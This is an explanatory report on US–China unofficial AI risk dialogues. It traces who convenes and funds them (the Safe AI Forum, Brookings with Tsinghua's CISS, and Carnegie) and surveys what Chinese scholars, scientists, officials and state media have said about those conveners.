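# How China sees Western-funded nonprofits that convene AI risk dialogues

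## What are unofficial AI risk dialogues, and who convenes them?

Unofficial AI risk dialogues are private meetings at which experts and former officials from different countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. The United States and China build the most advanced systems, so the most is at stake in meetings between Western and Chinese experts. American and other Western nonprofits start and raise money for many of these dialogues. Some of the nonprofits have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. The movement is a large source of funds and staff for work on AI risk.

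A Chinese scholar invited by such a body might reasonably wonder whose purposes it serves. It is hard to establish whether Chinese officials and scholars regard these hosts as independent, because they have said little in public about the hosts' funding. Much of the evidence is indirect and comes from Chinese law, general warnings by the security services, and who attends the dialogues.

### Official and unofficial tracks

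Diplomats classify talks by the official status of the participants. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that some serving officials attend in a private capacity. Unofficial talks are attractive because participants can raise ideas without committing their governments. A retired general can suggest an idea that the defence ministry has never approved, and the ministry can later take it up or ignore it.

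Participants in an unofficial dialogue do not speak on behalf of their governments, though governments may know about the meeting and the organisers may want to influence official policy. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published shortly before the first official talks in 2024, the organisers explained that they had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments become confident enough to deal with each other directly.

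The dialogues' agendas differ, but some dangers come up repeatedly. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Another is misuse by non-state actors, such as a terrorist group using a model to attack a power grid or develop a pathogen. A third is the use of AI in nuclear command, where software could come to make, or badly distort, a decision to launch.

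Chinese experts raise the same dangers. In May 2026, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* collected several of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, pointed to the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors, and to the chance that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods, provided that China was not placed in risk frameworks defined by the United States alone. Cai was writing about relations between states, but the worry also applies to private meetings, where someone has to decide what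 counts as a risk.

### What a convener does

The convener is the organisation that starts a dialogue, invites participants, sets the agenda and, in most cases, finds the money. These jobs give it influence over what is discussed and by whom. It can, for example, schedule a meeting about loss of control and leave out American export controls on chips. Its choice of guests determines whether engineers or diplomats do most of the talking. The convener also picks the venue, in practice a neutral place that both delegations can reach, and sets the rules on what participants may repeat afterwards. A common choice is the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

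The Brookings dialogue shows all of these choices. The topic was AI in national security, and the guests were specialists in national security technology. They met quietly in neutral countries, and two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue. CISS, a Chinese institution, convened the teams jointly with Brookings rather than attending only as a guest. An institution in that position has some say over the topic and presumably a good deal of say over its own delegation.

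### The main conveners

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) is the youngest of the American conveners. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where scientists from around the world discuss extreme risks. SAIF began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that provided its legal and administrative home. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced the end of that arrangement after SAIF obtained its own charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The announcement calls SAIF "independent" in the sense of organisationally separate, but FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity, and the two teams planned to stay in close contact.

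The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, does both research and dialogue. Its China AI Initiative studies Chinese AI through Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Scott Singer, one of the initiative's two directors, "convenes Track 2 dialogues between U.S. and Chinese AI experts", according to the author note in Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The note lists no Chinese partner and describes Singer as the convener, so it doesn't quite show that Carnegie formally hosts the dialogues.

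The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private foundation in Geneva that mediates in armed conflicts, is a useful comparison because it is not American.

| Convener | Country | Legal form | Chinese partner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | United States | Nonprofit, separate from FAR.AI since 2025 | None named in the 2025 announcement | Scientists from around the world |
| Brookings | United States | Nonprofit think tank | CISS, Tsinghua University | Experts on national security technology |
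| Carnegie | United States | Nonprofit think tank | None named in Singer's author note | American and Chinese AI experts |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Switzerland | Private foundation | Not established | Conflict parties, officials and experts, depending on the project |

The three American bodies have the same legal form but otherwise have little in common. SAIF exists to hold meetings about extreme AI risk. Brookings and Carnegie are large institutions that publish on American policy every week, and dialogues with Chinese experts are a small part of their work. Chinese readers can look up what a Brookings or Carnegie scholar thinks about export controls.

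### Where official talks stand

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023, and the two governments held a single round, in Geneva in May 2024. In Singer's account, it went badly: the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* is more positive, crediting the round with the agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. After Geneva, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

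The freeze began to lift when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they came after about four months, as part of a trade negotiation. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to the state broadcaster's report of the same briefing, 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* ("Commerce ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI"). Lim and Kok (2026)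 reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a proposal emerged around the same time for a system to notify the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security.

The two governments agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington. *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on 26 September, announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua kept the older term.

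According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States hoped the November round would lead to shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

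It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks mentions it. On 24 November, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

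### Why unofficial talks continue

If ministers are now talking to each other, one could reasonably ask what purpose the nonprofits still serve. They cannot run an incident hotline, and their agreements are not binding.

Matt Sheehan, Singer's co-director at Carnegie, argues for exchanges that help each country make its own systems safer without waiting for a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes holding some of these exchanges through the governmental dialogue and leaving less sensitive matters to Track II. He expects them to be useful even if the two sides do not trust each other. An American who hears a Chinese counterpart describe a testing programme cannot verify it, but can usually tell whether the counterpart has thought hard about the problem. That has some value when each side would otherwise assume that the other is neglecting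 safety.

Unofficial dialogues can also help governments prepare for official talks. The Geneva round suffered because the two delegations had come to discuss different things, and a private meeting beforehand is a good way to discover such a mismatch. Unofficial groups can also take time to work on vocabulary. The Brookings and CISS teams have been compiling a glossary, starting with terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than trying to negotiate common ones.

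Official negotiators have run into the same problem. In October 2026 the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) previewed the next official round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue discuss in November?"). The article's first item was what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It argued that later coordination would be impossible without an agreed answer. Yuyuan Tantian had prepared by talking to, among others, core participants in US–China Track II dialogues and third-party organisations that shuttle between the two countries. So at least one state-media outlet considers people involved in unofficial dialogues worth consulting about the official agenda. The article did not name the organisations or discuss who funds them.

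Track II dialogues also continue when official talks stop. By the Geneva round, the Brookings dialogue had lasted through two American administrations and a pandemic. Its participants had also reached a common understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, some months before the two governments agreed on much the same principle. This order of events fits the idea that unofficial talks prepare official ones, but does not prove it, since both governments had their own reasons to want that principle.

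### Independence, neutrality and acceptability

People who praise or distrust a convener tend to conflate independence, neutrality and acceptability. A convener is independent if no government or donor directs it, neutral if it favors neither side, and acceptable as long as both sides are willing to attend.

Suppose two villages quarrel over a river, and a retired judge from the upstream village invites both councils to dinner. The judge is independent, because nobody tells the judge what to do and the judge pays for the food out of a pension. But the judge is not neutral, because the judge privately sides with the upstream farmers and puts their complaints at the top of the agenda. The downstream council still comes, because it wants to learn what the other village is planning and nobody else has offered to host. The judge is therefore acceptable to both councils. A clerk on the upstream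 council's payroll could run a fair dinner, and so be neutral without being independent, but the downstream council might still stay at home.

When a Tsinghua scholar travels to Munich to meet a team from Brookings, the trip is good evidence that Brookings is an acceptable partner. It is almost no evidence of what the scholar thinks of the meeting's funders, since the scholar may be mistaken about who paid or may never have asked.

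## Who pays the conveners?

The American conveners have different donors. Published grants to SAIF come mostly from donors who worry about catastrophic AI risk, and the largest sum is from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism. Two private funders with no evident connection to that movement paid for the Brookings–CISS dialogue. Brookings and Carnegie as institutions have a much wider set of donors, including governments and technology companies.

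### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruists believe that some ways of helping do far more good than others, and that donors should compare them before giving. Early followers mostly compared charities that fight disease and poverty. Some later argued that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because so many future lives depend on it, and they came to see AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. The movement has no membership list, and a convener can take money from effective altruists without sharing their philosophy, so grants and staff are easier to trace than beliefs.

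Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a survey of grantmakers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The survey ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder of AI safety, although it supports about a dozen causes.

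Open Philanthropy has stated its aims publicly. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which covers grants up to 2020, explains that the organisation cares most about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It places this work in its longtermist portfolio, which is based on the view that effects on the distant future matter a great deal morally. It funds research and efforts to get governments and companies to adopt the resulting ideas. A dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists about extreme risks fits that programme well.

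### The Safe AI Forum

SAIF grew out of the first IDAIS. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI organised the meeting in October 2023 with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy conferences. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the meeting, later founded SAIF.

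Donations to SAIF in 2023 went through FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor. FAR.AI also paid McGurk. Its tax return for 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists McGurk as "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director" with total pay of $164,567.

The separation seems to have been gradual. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates it to the second half of 2024, but *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* announced its completion only in May 2025. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, had already given SAIF's own legal entity $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to the grant list in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*.

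Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* reports the largest published sum, $1,167,513 across two grants, but gives no dates. Good Ventures lists the same two grants on its own site, so adding the two listings together would count the money twice. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* reports two further, smaller grants, each for 12 months. Packard is a large Californian family foundation, better known for conservation than for AI.

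| Donor | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $1,167,513, in two grants | Not given | SAIF's work on AI policy |
| Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 | 2024 | General support of IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

These grants add up to about $2.1 million. Coefficient Giving provided 55% of that, and Tallinn another 24%. Tallinn's interests overlap with those of effective altruism, though it would be too simple to call him an effective altruist donor. The same list includes $200,000 for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of the movement. If his gift to SAIF counts as money from the movement, then the movement provided nearly four-fifths of SAIF's published funding. None of the listed donors is a government or an AI company.

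SAIF may have other donors, which would change these proportions. The figures all come from the donors. Neither the announcement of SAIF's separation from FAR.AI nor its recent job advertisement names a funder.

### FAR.AI's donors

FAR.AI's income is relevant because SAIF's early funding passed through its accounts. But FAR.AI is mainly a research organisation, so its donors did not necessarily fund the dialogues.

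Most of FAR.AI's money arrived through intermediaries. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of American tax filings, records $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About four-fifths came from two charities that manage donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust ($14.6 million) and Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($10.8 million). A donor using such a fund gives money to the charity, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. The tax filings then show the charity as the giver and omit the original donor's name.

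A donor's own records sometimes supply what the tax filings leave out. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* reports a grant of $625,000 in December 2022. The tax filings show $625,000 from Silicon Valley Community Foundation to FAR.AI in the same year, and no grant of that size from Good Ventures. This was probably the same money. If so, the tax filings alone understate how much FAR.AI received from Open Philanthropy, because they list only $1.4 million from Good Ventures over the whole period.

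Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists a much larger grant of $12 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2024, which FAR.AI was to pass on to technical researchers. This grant equals about half of FAR.AI's $24.3 million revenue for the year and had nothing to do with dialogues. FAR.AI reported spending just under $2 million on events and workshops in 2024 but gave no separate figure for SAIF's meetings, so it is unclear how much it spent on IDAIS.

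The tax filings also list a $300,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to FAR.AI in 2024, under the heading "Special Initiatives". Packard's 2025 grant to SAIF had the same heading and amount. The 2024 money may also have been for IDAIS, or the two records may describe a single grant that moved with the project, but the filings don't confirm either explanation.

FAR.AI's donor base has broadened since then. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for 2025. Three are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The other two are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body for leading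 AI developers. CSET was an Open Philanthropy grantee in 2019, so some of these supporters are more closely connected than the list suggests. A suspicious reader in Beijing might well notice that the list includes a national-security research centre and an industry fund. But FAR.AI secured these commitments in the year SAIF finished leaving, so they are weak evidence of who pays for IDAIS now.

### Brookings and Carnegie

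Brookings names two funders for its dialogue with CISS, the Berggruen Institute and Australia's Minderoo Foundation. The investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Minderoo's founders, Andrew and Nicola Forrest, made their fortune in iron ore, most of which goes to Chinese steel mills, so they have a commercial reason to want calm relations with China.

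The Berggruen Institute has supported SAIF too. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* names it as SAIF's partner for the third IDAIS, in Venice in 2024. The scientists met in the institute's building there, the Casa dei Tre Oci, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Noema is the institute's magazine, so a single donor provided the venue and published a favourable account of the meeting. The institute is a partner of both SAIF and Brookings, which connects the two but doesn't connect Brookings to effective altruism.

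Brookings and Carnegie have other income that may support the staff who run their dialogues. Carnegie began in 1910 with $10 million from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, and its endowment still covers part of its budget. Both also raise money every year and publish their donors' names by size of gift. Large foundations such as Hewlett have supported both. Brookings has also taken money from the governments of Qatar and Norway, and from Google and Microsoft. Carnegie's donors have included the British foreign ministry, Google and Facebook.

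Donor lists rarely show which gift paid for which meeting. A general grant from Google might pay for some of a dialogue team's overhead, or for none of its costs. The funders of the Track II dialogues that Scott Singer convenes at Carnegie are also hard to identify.

### How close is each convener to effective altruism?

SAIF has by far the closest ties. It has direct grants from Coefficient Giving and may have received earlier support through FAR.AI, whose chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board. According to FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide*, SAIF's executive director previously studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy funded while the centre was part of Oxford University. In late 2025, Harsimran's post *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate* advertised a job at SAIF on the Effective Altruism Forum. Together with the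 grants, this suggests that SAIF finds much of its support among people who know each other. The advertisement alone doesn't make SAIF an effective altruist organisation, since employers of all kinds advertise where the suitable candidates are.

| Convener | Closest known tie | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Direct grants, and shared staff and board | $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy; Gleave's board seat; Heide's earlier post |
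| SAIF as a project of FAR.AI, from 2023 | Possible grants through an intermediary | Open Philanthropy's support for FAR.AI; SAIF's share unknown |
| Brookings, in its dialogue with CISS | None found | Berggruen and Minderoo are the only named funders |
| Carnegie | None found up to 2020 | Absent from Open Philanthropy's list of AI governance grants |

The entry for Carnegie is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's list of 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 includes Washington think tanks such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, but not Brookings or the Carnegie Endowment. The list is old, however, and Longterm Wiki now counts more than 2,600 grants by Coefficient Giving across all its causes, so a later grant to Brookings or Carnegie would not be surprising. But one grant to an institution with dozens of programmes would mean much less than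 a grant that covers a large part of a small nonprofit's budget.

### How a donor can shape a dialogue without giving orders

Open Philanthropy's account of its grantmaking begins with a case it admires. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the MacArthur foundation and the Carnegie foundation (a grantmaker separate from the Carnegie Endowment) funded a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president then arranged for the researchers to brief two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within the year the senators had introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The foundations chose the question, paid capable people to study it, and got the answer to lawmakers, over whom they had no authority.

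Donors to AI dialogues can have the same sort of influence, much of it before anyone is invited. The committee that approved Tallinn's gift to IDAIS doesn't take applications. Its members decide what projects they would like to see and then approach people who could run them. Coefficient Giving also finds most of its grantees through its own research. A nonprofit that wanted to convene Chinese and American experts on, say, the effect of chip controls on Chinese universities might never hear from either donor. So even if no donor edits an agenda, a dialogue on loss of control gets money while one on chip controls may not.

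Staffing has a similar effect, because a convener that hires from a small field of people who already worry about extreme AI risk will probably put that risk on the agenda without being asked.

The need to renew grants puts the most direct pressure on conveners. Packard's second grant to SAIF was half the size of its first, and both were for a single year. Nothing indicates that Packard was unhappy with a meeting, and foundations taper their support for many reasons. But a small organisation on 12-month grants has to think about what its donors will want to read in its next report.

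There is a good argument that who pays the conveners matters less than it seems. SAIF's donors probably chose it because it already wanted to work on extreme risks, in which case the money made the meetings possible without changing their subject. Prominent Chinese scientists also backed the subject from the start. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua, were two of the four scientists who convened the first IDAIS. Still, a donor's influence is easiest to miss when all the participants agree with the donor, and this argument doesn't explain why other subjects go without funding.

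### What safeguards do the conveners state?

In October 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published advice for organisers of AI safety dialogues. One of SAIF's co-founders co-wrote it. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* recommends that a dialogue neither favour nor appear to favour the United States or China, and suggests non-partisan funding as one way to achieve this.

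SAIF's known donors are private, which fits part of the advice. It is less clear whether they look non-partisan from Beijing, because Tallinn's list also includes a grant for research relevant to the US agency that runs export controls. IAPS has received $828,049 from Open Philanthropy, which has therefore supported both the dialogue and the institute that advised on how to fund one.

FAR.AI has the most detailed rules. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its annual revenue. It also keeps the right to publish its findings, apart from confidential information, and posts its tax returns. These rules protect FAR.AI's research from AI companies, but they do not cap funding from a single philanthropist. Reliance on one donor is the more relevant risk for a body like SAIF, which is now a separate organisation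 in any case.

Brookings states that it has a diverse range of funders and that each publication represents only its authors' views. This assurance is useful to readers of its papers, but it doesn't cover the agenda or guest list of a private meeting. Convening jointly with CISS is probably a better safeguard, because it gives a Chinese institution some say over both.

### Who pays for the Chinese participants?

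Brookings' account suggests that Berggruen and Minderoo covered at least some of the Chinese team's costs, though Brookings doesn't say so outright. CISS may have paid for its own flights and hotels. Tsinghua is a state university, so Chinese public money presumably pays its scholars' salaries while they attend.

Even less is public about IDAIS. FAR.AI spent $576,049 on travel in 2024, while SAIF was still separating from it, but the tax return doesn't identify the travellers. The only foreign grants FAR.AI reported that year went to Europe, so it probably made none to Chinese institutions, but it could still have bought Chinese scientists' plane tickets.

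### What could an outsider in Beijing find out?

A researcher at a Chinese ministry could assemble most of this in a day or two without special access. The donors' websites show that Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Packard have supported SAIF. FAR.AI's website explains where SAIF came from and who joined its board. With a few more clicks, the researcher could find the connection to effective altruism and the same donors' other grants in Washington.

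Some details could easily mislead such a researcher. Packard filed its 2026 grant for IDAIS under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". This is an American foundation's internal label for a scientists' meeting, but a security official used to looking for foreign political influence might see a political purpose in it. Open Philanthropy describes its grants as support for SAIF's "work on AI policy", which could mean either dialogues or advice to Western governments.

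The funding details that haven't been disclosed would be more useful than those that have. The original donors behind most of National Philanthropic Trust's money for FAR.AI are anonymous, and the public copy of FAR.AI's 2024 tax return leaves out the names of its contributors. Coefficient Giving's page on SAIF omits the dates and intended length of its grants. Brookings hasn't published how much Berggruen and Minderoo gave. The grant agreements are private, so an outsider can't check whether a donor asked for a particular topic, a place in the dialogue or a report afterwards.

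## What have Chinese officials and scholars said about the conveners?

Chinese scholars who work with Western conveners write about the dialogues fairly often and favourably. Serving officials hardly mention them. Some Chinese commentators distrust American think tanks in general, and one named Brookings' donors in a 2013 article unrelated to AI. No public Chinese criticism of the AI dialogues' funding has surfaced.

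A policy scholar addressing Americans, a computer scientist signing a joint statement and a newspaper commentator have different jobs and audiences, so one's opinion is weak evidence of what the others think. None of them speaks for the government.

### Scholars at state-linked institutes

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, wrote about the official talks that were about to resume. The American magazine *Foreign Policy* published the essay on 31 August, and CISS reposted it three days later with a Chinese translation. Xiao said that international experts were already discussing many of the technical issues at IDAIS and in a growing number of Track II dialogues, and concluded that the main obstacles were "less technical than political".

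Xiao treats IDAIS simply as a place where experts meet, and she doesn't mention SAIF or its donors. Most of the political obstacles she describes are government actions, such as new sanctions just before a round of talks. She asks for safe venues, online or in third countries, where experts can disagree openly without causing political or regulatory trouble for themselves or their employers. Western nonprofits already provide such venues, so she is in effect asking for more of what they do.

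The Chinese translation of Xiao's American magazine article keeps both the sentence about IDAIS and the request for safe venues, so Xiao was willing to make the same case to readers in China, where an author might be less kind to Western-run meetings.

She had made a similar argument in May, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she wrote that Track II talks had "continued quietly" despite the tensions and remained valuable because they reduce misunderstanding. She added that she had seen experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. Xiao also accuses the United States of using rules and safety arguments to hold China back, and she thinks Washington should stop viewing every aspect of AI governance in terms of containment. She does not criticise the organisers of the dialogues in the essay.

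Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao describes Track II as "an important supplementary channel" to official talks. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection that CISS published in June, Sun favors extending the governments' agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other powerful strategic weapons. This would first require deciding which weapons count, and he suggests starting that discussion in Track II.

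The introduction to the same collection describes the dialogue with Brookings as a joint undertaking, with 14 rounds since October 2019. CISS (2026) likewise used "co-hosted" for the fourteenth round, which brought more than 40 people to Munich in February. Partners naturally describe shared projects this way, but the wording also makes the dialogue seem partly Chinese to Chinese readers, so a critic who called it an American instrument would be accusing Tsinghua too.

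CISS describes a European convener in much the same way. Its report on a China–Europe dialogue (2026) covers four rounds held "jointly" with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss foundation, in 2024 and 2025. CISS doesn't express more reservations about the American host than the Swiss one when it introduces them.

CISS itself has raised the most sceptical question about Track II, which is whether the dialogues are "merely empty talk". In late May, Xiao hosted CISS's podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) with three guests who had experience of such talks: Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, Yao Xu of Fudan University, and Fu Hongyu, who leads a technology ethics research group at Alibaba. They discussed the question for more than six minutes, starting about 13 minutes in. Presumably some of the audience suspects that the dialogues achieve little, but someone could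 suspect that regardless of who funds them. None of the 11 topics in the published running order concerns the dialogues' organisers or donors.

The speakers' ties to these dialogues make their praise informed but less reliable as evidence. Xiao and Sun belong to an institute that co-hosts one of the dialogues, and the podcast guests had taken part in such talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is more reserved about the relationship, attributing the dialogue's survival to mutual interest and explicitly not to mutual trust.

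### Technical scientists

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the first IDAIS, are probably the people in China best placed to judge SAIF. Their public record on SAIF consists mostly of signatures on statements. Both attended the fifth IDAIS, in London in April 2026, and signed its closing statement.

Yao's and Zhang's institutes at Tsinghua publicised the London meeting in Chinese and English. In Chinese, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), which Zhang founded, said that four scientists, including Yao and Zhang, had started IDAIS. It named SAIF and an Oxford University institute as co-hosts of the meeting. FAR.AI had described itself as an organiser of the first meeting. The two accounts are compatible, since the scientists could have started a series that a nonprofit organised. But the Chinese account did not mention FAR.AI, so its readers would see IDAIS as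 a scientists' initiative with two Tsinghua founders.

The English announcement from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, says more about SAIF. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) calls SAIF "the organizer of IDAIS" and reports that its chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua in March for discussions with Yao and others. The announcement credits a writer, an editor and a reviewer, who apparently saw no need to play down the visit or explain who funds SAIF.

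The London statement is modest evidence of how Chinese scientists see the series. It calls for governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack capability at which a model needs testing and a delayed release, and to back the arrangement with law. It describes delay as especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot recall them. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, so the proposal would constrain them heavily. Yao and Zhang signed the statement anyway, and Zhang's institute published the full text in Chinese. A scientist who suspected SAIF of working to hold back Chinese AI would probably have refused to sign. But signing shows only agreement with the text, and Yao and Zhang could still dislike SAIF's donors.

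### Officials

We found no public statement by a serving Chinese official about SAIF, IDAIS or the Brookings and Carnegie dialogues. Officials comment on AI talks between governments. Before the May summit, for example, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Former officials are freer to speak. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, but her remark, like Xie's, was not about who should host it.

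Officials have been much sharper about American AI companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI systems. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". That month, the minister of state security also published an essay on AI that put hostile foreign forces high on its list of dangers.

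The London scientists had issued grave warnings five months earlier, and the ministry's objection could in principle apply to them too. Nobody in the ministry seems to have said so publicly. Perhaps officials judge a warning by who gives it, and trust Yao and Zhang more than an American chief executive whose company competes with Chinese ones. The two proposals also differ, since delaying the release of a dangerous model is much less drastic than slowing the whole field. Another possibility is that the ministry never considered IDAIS worth commenting on.

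Chinese government agencies meet American nonprofits in public when the format suits them. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that agency representatives joined the third China–US Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, alongside the Asia Society, a New York nonprofit. According to MLex's summary of the broadcast, *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), AI was on the agenda. The dialogue broadly covered trade, technology and political trust, so it is weak evidence about the specialised AI meetings.

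### How state media describe the conveners

State media that write in English for foreigners treat the Washington think tanks as ordinary, respectable institutions. *Navigating Sino-U.S. relations beyond diplomacy*, a December 2023 Beijing Review article that praises Track II at length, calls the Carnegie Endowment "a nonpartisan international affairs think tank". American think tanks often describe themselves as nonpartisan, and the magazine may have copied the word without much thought. It means that an organisation sides with neither the Democrats nor the Republicans, so a nonpartisan institution can still be firmly on the American side against China.

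In the same article, Wang Peng of Renmin University comes closer to the question of independence. Wang, who had visited Washington that November, told the magazine that American media and government narratives often shape what Americans think about China. He also found many American experts eager for other perspectives. Wang was speaking of American opinion in general. He worries that his American counterparts have absorbed their government's assumptions, which could happen even at a think tank that receives no government money.

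*China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, has covered Brookings events in the same matter-of-fact way. Its *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on an October discussion at Brookings. The article gave the job title of Carnegie's Matt Sheehan and quoted him at some length, without warning readers about his employer.

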